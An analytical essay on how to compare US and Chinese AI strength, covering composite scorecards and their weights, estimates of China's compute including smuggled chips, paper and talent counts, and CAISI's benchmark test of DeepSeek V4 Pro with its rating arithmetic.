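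A military does not automatically get its country's best model. Early in 2026 the US government said it would ban Anthropic's technology from Pentagon contracts and label the company a supply-chain risk, although JPMorganChase considered Anthropic's Mythos the most strategically important model of the time.

Heavy investment in AI does not guarantee economic gain. JPMorganChase estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese firms $98 billion, but in May 2026 the bank could not find the hoped-for productivity gains in national statistics. The size of any gain will depend on each country's mix of industries. Health care accounts for nearly a fifth of US output, so the American gain depends heavily on whether AI makes hospitals more efficient, whereas China's strength in robotics favors its factories. Beijing's target of 70 percent adoption by 2027 is little evidence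 of results.

### How scorecards turn many answers into one

A composite index, or scorecard, puts many indicators on a common scale and combines them. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes one that compares 36 countries, according to its *AI Index Report 2026*. In 2024, HAI used weights from a panel of experts, and the United States came first by a significant margin. The United States led again in 2025, followed by China and India, according to Al Majalla's *The global AI race heats up*.

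JPMorganChase compares the United States and China on seven dimensions: policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and military and security. For each, it judges who has the advantage and which way the advantage is moving. It concludes that the United States still leads overall, but by a narrower and more fragile margin than most people assume. It publishes no numerical weights, so a reader who thinks energy matters more than finance cannot work out whether the conclusion would change.

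Rhodium Group divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and scores each from 0 to 4. Most scores are market shares converted to this scale. For instance, the United States and its partners make 98 percent of the machines that implant ions in chips, so they score 3.9. Rhodium then averages product scores into sublayer scores, and sublayer scores into layer scores.

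Even a plain average is a choice of weights. In Rhodium's semiconductor layer, older types of chip count as much as the most advanced. China scores 1.7 on the older chips against 2.0 for the United States and its partners, and 0.3 against 3.6 on the advanced ones. Someone asking about frontier models should look mainly at the advanced chips, while someone asking about robots and cars needs the older ones too.

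In the layer for AI models, Rhodium scores China level with the United States and its partners at 2.7, although China's best models trail by months. The score combines test results with downloads of open-weight models, and Chinese developers had 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, against 31 percent for Americans. It therefore mixes the question of who has the best model with whose models people download.

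Rhodium gives no overall score, but readers can calculate one from its table. Averaging all eight layers equally gives China 1.74 and the United States 1.31. Averaging only chips, cloud services, models and applications gives the United States 2.30 and China 1.25.

Invented numbers make it easier to see why the order changes. Suppose an analyst scores states A and B out of 10 on three components:

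| State | Compute | Models | Adoption | Total with weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent | Total with weights of 25, 25 and 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.25 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second, although the component scores are the same. With equal weights both states get exactly 7. If w is the weight on adoption, and compute and models share the rest equally, then

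A's total − B's total = 2.5(1 − w) − 5w = 2.5 − 7.5w

which is zero when w is one third. People who disagree about the ranking of A and B are really disagreeing about whether adoption deserves more than a third of the weight. That is a useful thing to know, and the final ranking hides it.

The result also depends on how the analyst combines the scores. An average lets a strong component make up for a weak one. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root penalizes weak components more, and turns the tie at equal weights into a narrow win for B, 6.8 to 6.6.

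Experts can supply weights, though they agree more on some subjects than on others. The 57 specialists who answered GAO's survey overwhelmingly ranked research as the most important factor in developing AI, but their rankings for deploying it were spread more evenly over five factors. An index can also give something a large weight by accident, by putting small weights on several measures of nearly the same thing. The Tortoise Media index, one of those GAO reviewed, counts AI patents four ways, by applicant and by inventor, both when filed and when granted.

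### Where the rival competes and nobody measures

Changing the weights does not fix a scorecard that leaves out something important. Rhodium argues that the usual American list of chips, cloud services and models overstates the American position because it covers what Americans do best. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage, while China is betting that wide use and AI in physical machines will matter more. An analyst who measures only the most capable models is judging both countries by the American bet.

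Such a list omits germanium, for example. The metal goes into the core of optical fiber, which AI data centers use in large quantities, and China controls about 79 percent of world production. In 2023 Beijing targeted germanium and gallium in response to American chip controls. A state short of advanced chips can therefore try to slow its rival's data centers instead of catching up in chips, and a comparison of chip stocks would not show this.

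Chinese analysts can overlook things too. In Rhodium's account, Beijing had settled into a strategy of cheap, "good enough" open-weight models when Mythos showed that a rival's lead at the frontier could expose Chinese networks. Counting robots and model downloads would not have revealed that danger.

A rival may take a different route only because it has no better option. Rhodium attributes China's emphasis on deployment largely to American chip controls, and thinks this approach will succeed only if foreign markets stay open to Chinese products. It still helps to draft the scorecard the rival's planners would write and check which of its measures are missing from one's own.

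### What scorecards are good for

Scorecards have faults, but they make specialists look beyond their own field. A chip specialist may not know that China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice the American total. A scorecard that keeps the same method every year can also show changes over time, though it has the same weakness as the CIA's ruble estimates.

Analysts who use scorecards also have to defend their favorite indicators. One who believes that compute decides everything has to explain why a country short of compute does well on other measures. The most useful scorecards publish their component scores so that readers can try other weights. Users of Stanford's tool can set their own, as TechRepublic's *Stanford Report* noted. If a country stays first under every sensible set of weights, its rank is worth reporting. A country that scores higher than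 its rivals on every component would stay first under any weights, but neither the United States nor China does so in Rhodium's table.

### Writing a question that evidence can answer

A well-posed question names an actor, an opponent, a task, a date and a threshold:

Can [actor], against [opponent], do [task] by [date], to the standard of [threshold]?

The five questions might look like this once an analyst has filled in the form. The thresholds are only illustrations.

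| Actor | Opponent | Task | Date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any Chinese developer | The best American developer | Release a model that matches the American one | December 2027 | Equal score on a test whose questions neither developer has seen |
| One American company | All Chinese developers | Build a stronger model without their knowledge | December 2028 | Twelve months ahead of their best model |
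| US electricity companies | Chinese state hackers with the best models they can get | Restore power after an attack | December 2027 | 95 percent of customers within 72 hours |
| The PLA | US and Taiwanese forces | Use AI to track ships during a blockade of Taiwan | During 2028 | 80 percent of ships located every hour, despite jamming |
| China's economy | The US economy | Raise output per hour worked by using AI | 2026 to 2036 | A larger total gain, in percent |

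The choice of actor determines whether allies count. The United States alone scores 0.7 on Rhodium's semiconductor layer, barely above China's 0.6, because most of the production is in other countries. With its partners it scores 3.2. An analyst who uses the higher figure assumes that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands will cooperate, which is a large assumption in a war over Taiwan.

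The date matters because the answer can change quickly. In August 2026, Rhodium expected China to have a model as capable as Mythos within months, so an assessment of cyber strength from that spring could be wrong by winter. Without a threshold, the analyst can redefine a "decisive" lead to fit whatever evidence turns up.

Precise questions can be too narrow. An official worried about a war over Taiwan cares about much more than tracking ships, so the analyst will usually need several questions for each worry. The analyst should write them down before looking at any scores, because it is tempting to choose questions that can be answered with one's favorite figures.

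## Turn counts of chips, papers and engineers into ranges

Counts are useful once the analyst has written down the questions, because the answers depend partly on each side's resources. But a single figure doesn't show how it was produced. For each count, the analyst should record a central estimate, a range, and the direction in which the method probably errs.

### How many AI chips China has

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a lot when a trained model is answering users. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Those chips come to only 224,000 H100e, though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

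Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they cover different things. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to trace where chips ended up, and reports that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all of China's compute, and its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or about 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million.

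| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Basis | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial filings | Small |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments, press reports, dealers | Too low |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports | Too high, if chips fall short of their specifications |
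| Compute used abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Tenders and lists of known projects | Either way |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | | |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures. That is right only if all four estimates err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

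Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations alleging that smugglers had diverted nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. It scales this up using a guess at the share of smuggling that comes to light, most likely a quarter but anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and allows for false allegations and chips that never arrived. The result is about 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers in China, 38 to 150 in 2024, by 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year, which gives about 700,000. Blending the two gives 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

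Two unproven cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged chips. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Customs data give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Counts of Chinese chips tend to err the other way, because much of what goes into them is foreign. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to get about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Together they were equivalent to about a million H100s. These chips belong in the current stock, but they are weak evidence of what China can make next year.

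Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the edges of Epoch's ranges. Only about 240,000 of the Huawei chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that leading AI chips depend on. A tally of factory capacity would miss this shortage. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the capacity of China's main chip factory at about 2.6 million AI chips a year. An analyst who treated that capacity as output would repeat the error of the missile gap.

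Output also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. In the simplest model

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

so large dies fail far more often than small ones. Huawei has cut its dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters. If the factory averages 0.3 defects per square centimeter, the yield rises from 14 to 30 percent. Outsiders have to guess the defect rate, and a small error in it changes the output a lot.

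Compute abroad is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies may know how much they rent to Chinese customers but don't publish it. Such renting was generally legal until the United States tightened its rules in November 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could train large models by renting compute abroad, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That doubt seems mistaken, since training needs fast links among the chips and a slow link to Beijing does little harm.

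The White House has made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) quotes its analyst Chris McGuire as saying that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. The original statement was less certain about the training. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports. If Moonshot did train K3 there, a count of chips inside China would have missed the ones used to train the country's best model.

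In a companion piece in ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked backward from demand. He estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He divided that by 55 percent, because chips that serve users are sometimes idle, and added 128,000 for training, which gave 558,000. He then divided by 20 percent, his guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at any moment, and reached a total of 2.8 million.

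The match with the other ChinaTalk estimate is weak confirmation. At 10 percent the answer would be 5.6 million and at 30 percent 1.9 million, so almost any plausible total would have matched. The last division also double-counts some of the idle time already covered by the 55 percent.

Satellite images offer a check independent of anyone's accounts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses company statements and the cooling equipment visible in such images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100e, 7 percent of the largest American site's capacity. Analysts find only some of China's sites, so Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the verified Chinese total as a lower bound.

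### From chips to training compute

A country's chips produce frontier models only after several losses, which can be written as a product:

usable training compute = chips × performance per chip × share working × share given to frontier training

Performance per chip here means speed on real work, which is always below peak speed. Much of the gap comes from software, and Epoch AI puts Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers sent to help, and went back to Nvidia. It is hard to tell how common such failures are because at least 40 percent of top models come with no sign of the hardware their developers used, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose own training documents mentioned Huawei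 chips.

Estimates of how much China uses its AI chips differ. Its AI data centers had about 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. A Tencent Cloud executive put the average closer to 30 percent, according to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article warning of a compute bubble. He multiplied an efficiency of 0.6 (how fast the chips run) by a load of 0.5 (how fully they are occupied). The 0.6 belongs under performance per chip in the formula, so an analyst who has already discounted performance and then uses the 30 percent figure counts the same loss twice.

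The word "utilization" has at least five meanings in the industry, according to ifeng's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026). It can mean the share of racks that hold equipment, of machines that stay switched on, of chips under load, of training time not lost to delays and breakdowns, or of capacity that somebody pays for. JPMorganChase's much-quoted figure, up to 80 percent idle, covers data centers of every kind, including many with no AI chips. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary in the business daily Yicai, compares China's 36.8 percent with a vacancy rate of 1 percent in North America, but the North American figure measures unrented space while the Chinese one measures unused chip time.

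Most idle chips are in data centers that would never train a frontier model. China has more than 500 AI data centers, and local governments judge them by money invested, number of racks and rated compute. The Yicai commentary reports that centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are almost fully used, while many with lesser brands are largely idle. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that almost no chips in its cloud were idle. He had an incentive to say so, but companies that rent chips in Malaysia are probably not leaving good ones unused at home. Cutting the leading developers' chip counts by 70 percent would therefore make them look much weaker than they are.

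In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers and found that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ fifteenfold. Their own estimate is 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. America's lead is therefore a little over two to one in electricity but about seven to one in chips. Data center capacity includes ordinary computing, and China needs more power to get the same work from weaker chips.

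The last loss is compute used for something other than frontier training, and American totals need as much correction for it as Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that five American developers were together using about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world total. OpenAI had about 1.7 million (1.3 to 2.2 million) and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million (1.0 to 2.5 million), so Epoch cannot say with confidence which had more. OpenAI used roughly half its 2025 compute to serve about a billion users and the other half for research and training. In 2024, experiments used more of its research and training compute than final training runs did.

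### Why the product is so uncertain

Errors in a product multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Taking logarithms to base 2, the formula becomes

log₂(usable compute) = log₂(chips) + log₂(performance) + log₂(share working) + log₂(share to training)

If the analyst knows a factor to within a factor of 2, its logarithm is known to within 1 either way. When errors are independent, their squares add:

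combined error = √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2

An error of 2 in the base-2 logarithm means the answer could be 2² = 4 times too high or too low, so the top of the range is 16 times the bottom. If all four errors ran in the same direction, as can happen when one source supplies several of the factors, the answer would be 2⁴ = 16 times too high or too low.

Some illustrative figures show what survives this uncertainty. Suppose the chips in China's 2.8 million H100e reach 70 percent of their rated performance, half of them are working, and a fifth of those go to frontier research and training:

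2.8 million × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 200,000 H100e

With a factor of 4 either way, the range is 50,000 to 800,000. For the five American developers the same discounts for performance and idleness apply, but half their compute goes to research and training, because the starting figure already leaves out everyone else's chips:

6.1 million × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 million H100e

The United States leads by about five to one, but anything from a small lead to more than twenty to one is possible. The analyst can be fairly confident that the United States is ahead, but much less confident about the margin. The ratio is somewhat more certain than either total, because an error that affects both sides equally, such as overestimating real performance, cancels out.

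### Papers

China looks much stronger in counts of research papers. Its institutions produced about 23 percent of the world's AI publications in 2023, the largest share of any country, according to Stanford's AI Index for 2025. But of the 100 most-cited AI papers that year, 50 came from American institutions and 34 from Chinese ones.

Paper counts overstate the research output of countries that reward volume. For years Chinese universities and hospitals tied promotions and bonuses to the number of papers staff published, which brought customers to paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers worldwide in 2023. About 8,000 of them were in journals published by Hindawi, including some on computing.

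Citations are a better measure than paper counts, though researchers everywhere favor work from their own country. Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay measured this home bias and found it largest in China. After they corrected for it, China fell from second to fourth in the world ranking for scientific citations.

Paper counts leave out research that companies don't publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave no model size, hardware or training method. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish much more. A country whose best laboratories stop publishing therefore appears to fall behind even as its models improve. Paper counts may still help show which countries are training researchers over a decade, but they are nearly useless for comparing frontier models.

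### Engineers

China was on course to produce about 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, against roughly 40,000 in the United States, according to *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the Washington advocacy group ARI. It also had 7 million software engineers to America's 4 million in 2023. These totals matter for spreading AI through an economy, but very few of these people build frontier models. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and DeepSeek's main papers name about 200 researchers.

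The think tank MacroPolo tried to count this elite through papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In its 2022 data, 47 percent of the top fifth of researchers had earned their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there, compared with 42 percent in the United States. Among the top 2 percent, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China. China therefore leads when researchers are counted by origin, but the United States leads when they are counted by workplace. The workplace count is the right one for today's models, but many of the researchers behind America's lead could leave.

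The 2022 figures probably understate China's present position. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Counts of conference papers also leave out engineers who keep large clusters of chips running but don't publish. ARI found no good data on these engineers for either country.

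### Beckley's net resources

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley made a general case against gross counts. A large population raises a country's output and the size of its army, but the country also has to feed, police and protect those people. Only what remains is available for use against a rival. Few governments publish such costs over long periods, so Beckley used a shortcut:

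net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person = GDP² ÷ population

He studied rivalries such as Britain and China in the nineteenth century and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He then tested which measures best predicted the winners of wars and lesser disputes between 1816 and 2010. His product did better than both GDP alone and the Composite Index of National Capability, a standard measure that combines troops, military spending, total and urban population, steel and energy.

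The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that China's output in 1870 was nearly twice Britain's but its output per person was about a sixth, so Beckley's product of the two favors Britain by about three to one. That matches Britain's military success against China in that period. But on Maddison's estimates for 1820, the product favors China by about two to one, so it would have been a poor guide to the war of 1839 to 1842, which Britain won easily.

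Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz accepted the subtraction but proposed in 2020 to deduct only a subsistence income of about $3 a day per person. For China that comes to about $1.5 trillion a year, a small part of its output. At prices adjusted for the cost of living, China's surplus is then larger than America's. Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per person, favors the United States by a little over two to one at the same prices and by about ten to one at market exchange rates. The choice between these methods matters more than any error in the GDP figures.

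Beckley's product can also give odd results, such as ranking Switzerland well above Russia at market exchange rates. Records of past wars are a flawed test too, because governments tend to avoid wars they expect to lose. A state can concentrate on one goal while most of its people stay poor, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb.

Beckley's subtraction works better for compute than for whole countries, because it is easier to identify what to subtract. Corvino estimated that surveillance, military uses and the algorithms that recommend videos and products take up about a third of the compute China uses to run its models. An analyst comparing frontier training should deduct that compute, as well as the share OpenAI uses to serve users. For a comparison of economic gain, the analyst should keep some of it, since the gain comes from running models for people.

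### Why compute is still the best single count

Compute estimates, though uncertain, rank the two countries correctly at the frontier, while counts of papers and engineers would put China first. Two countries are a very small sample, but other evidence also suggests that compute matters. Experiments at OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 found that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as developers increase training compute. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips have paid up to twice the normal price, and few would do that for something inessential.

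A large lead in compute still produces a fairly small lead in models. RAND's commentary compares chips to factory lines. A country with fewer lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make as many or try as many designs. The commentary also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, which did not happen. In July 2026 McGuire still put them six to eight months behind.

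Growth rates help explain why the gap is only months. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together that is a twelvefold annual gain. If both countries had the same methods, a follower with 1/k of the leader's compute would trail by

lag in years = log k ÷ log 12

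With k at about 5.5, from the illustrative figures above, the lag is eight months. If k is anywhere from about 1.4 to 22, the lag is between two and fifteen months. The close match with McGuire's estimate is partly luck, because several inputs were guesses and Chinese developers may also have gained ground by distillation. But the calculation shows why an analyst who is wrong about a rival's chips by a factor of 4 can be wrong about its lag by only six or seven months.

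## Test the rival's models directly

Estimating a rival's lag from its chips means guessing how many work, how fast they run and what its engineers do with them. Running the rival's model on a set of tasks avoids those guesses, because the score already reflects any losses from idle chips or bad management and any gains from clever methods or theft.

Cold War analysts rarely got to examine a rival's equipment directly. For several years Western air forces feared the Soviet MiG-25 as an agile fighter, until a defecting pilot, Viktor Belenko, landed one in Japan in September 1976. American specialists took it apart and found a heavy steel interceptor that flew very fast in a straight line but turned badly. Most leading Chinese AI models are open-weight, so anyone who can rent enough chips can examine them. But tests cover only the models a developer has released and the tasks the tester thought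 to include.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, against models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The nine benchmarks covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not keep only the tests that favored the American models.

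Two of the nine were held-out benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. In it, the model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. A limited number of outsiders may have seen the semi-private questions.

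CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results on graduate-level science questions. It also controlled the software tools and the budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Token budgets make a large difference to results. In tests by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a budget of two million tokens when it handled hacking tasks that take a person about 3 hours. With ten million tokens, it handled tasks that take a person about 10 hours.

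The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's combined rating in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
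| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Combined rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 percentage points on six of the benchmarks and 35 points on the other three, which are PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. Those three include both held-out tests.

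DeepSeek scores 74 on SWE-Bench Verified but 44 on PortBench, though both test software engineering. The obvious explanation is contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data and the model scores well partly from memory. This is plausible for SWE-Bench Verified because OpenAI built it from real bugs in public software projects, and the fixes are public too.

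But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, falls just as far, from 73 to 41, and its scores are close to DeepSeek's on almost every test. The public tests may have become too easy to separate a good model from an excellent one, while the three harder tests may still be hard enough to do so. CAISI's table doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's drop comes from contamination and how much from the public tests being too easy. Either way, the public tests make the weaker model look better than it is, so an analyst should give the held-out tests more weight.

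### Turning scores into one rating

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, come to

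p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

When two models A and B attempt the same task, dividing one's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty:

odds of A ÷ odds of B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The statistical model therefore gives one AI model the same advantage in odds over another on every task, easy or hard. CAISI estimated all the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of which are older than the nine above. It weighted each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain, so the single cyber benchmark had as much influence as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

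CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points:

10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. What that means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 88 percent |
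| 90 percent | 39 percent |
| 50 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.8 percent |

A user might hardly notice the difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 on easy work, but DeepSeek nearly always fails on work at the edge of what GPT-5.5 can do.

Each rating has a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus 40, and the ratio of the odds is between 11 and 18. That interval covers only statistical error within the formula, which is a simplification. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME-2025, so its odds there have no finite value. On the other eight benchmarks, the ratios calculated from average scores are all well below 14, ranging from only 1.3 on FrontierScience to about 5 on the cyber test. Averaging lowers these ratios because every benchmark includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither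 can. Even so, the difference between 5 and 1.3 suggests that DeepSeek's weakness is concentrated in certain kinds of work, which a single ability score cannot show.

### Two months, eight months or 2.7 percent

DeepSeek's published results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Other measurements from around the same period differ again:

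| Measurement | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 months | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, April 2026 |
| CAISI | 8 months | CAISI's own suite, April 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average | An index of many benchmarks, from 2023 to the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule | Best open-weight against best closed models, January to May 2026 |
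| Stanford's AI Index | 2.7 percent | Ratings from users' votes, March 2026 |

Most of the difference between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's comes from the choice of benchmarks. A developer decides which results go into its launch report and has an incentive to leave out the bad ones. DeepSeek's report omitted all three benchmarks on which CAISI found the widest gaps. Publishing the best ten of twenty benchmark results makes a model look better than it is, even if all ten scores are accurate.

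A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If DeepSeek V4 matches GPT-5, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 55 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's statistical error of 40 points equals less than a month of lag, but a choice of tests that moves the rating by 300 points would change the estimated lag by five or six months.

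Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the highest score of any Chinese model released so far and finding the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month lag comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The three-year average is a poor guide to any particular month, and the newest models in this series date from December 2025.

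A more recent Epoch AI calculation compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin, which gives an average lag of four months. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch warns that both figures may be too small, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American companies hold back some of their best models.

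Stanford's 2.7 percent appears to be a ratio of two ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. The best models were rated around 1,500 at the time, so a 2.7 percent lead would be about 40 points, say 1,500 against 1,460. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, so the percentage is meaningless. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave every predicted vote unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6 percent (2,500 against 2,460). The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a 57.5 percent lead over DeepSeek on CAISI's scale, which is equally meaningless.

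A lead of 40 points implies that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow lead, but it measures which answers people like. Visitors to a website mostly ask questions that several models can answer well, so their votes will show a smaller gap than difficult engineering work does.

The word "lag" is also ambiguous, as *How far behind are open models?* discusses. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve steadily at the same rate.

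Suppose the leader and the follower both improve by 50 points a month and the follower is 350 points behind. The backward-looking lag, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, is seven months. The forward-looking lag, the time until the follower reaches the leader's current level, is also seven months. If the leader then releases a model that scores another 350 points higher, the backward-looking lag is still seven months, because the date when the leader passed the follower's level hasn't changed, but the forward-looking lag doubles to fourteen. An official who wants to know how long a new American capability will stay exclusive needs the forward-looking figure, but nearly every published lag is backward-looking.

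Measuring the lag by the first model on each side to cross a threshold also introduces a bias. The first model to cross often does so partly by luck, and the side with more models tested gets more chances to be lucky. This usually favors the closed American models and makes their lead look a little longer.

### Cyber capability

The leader did make such a jump in cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the existing trend. Analysts have watched how quickly Chinese models approach Mythos Preview.

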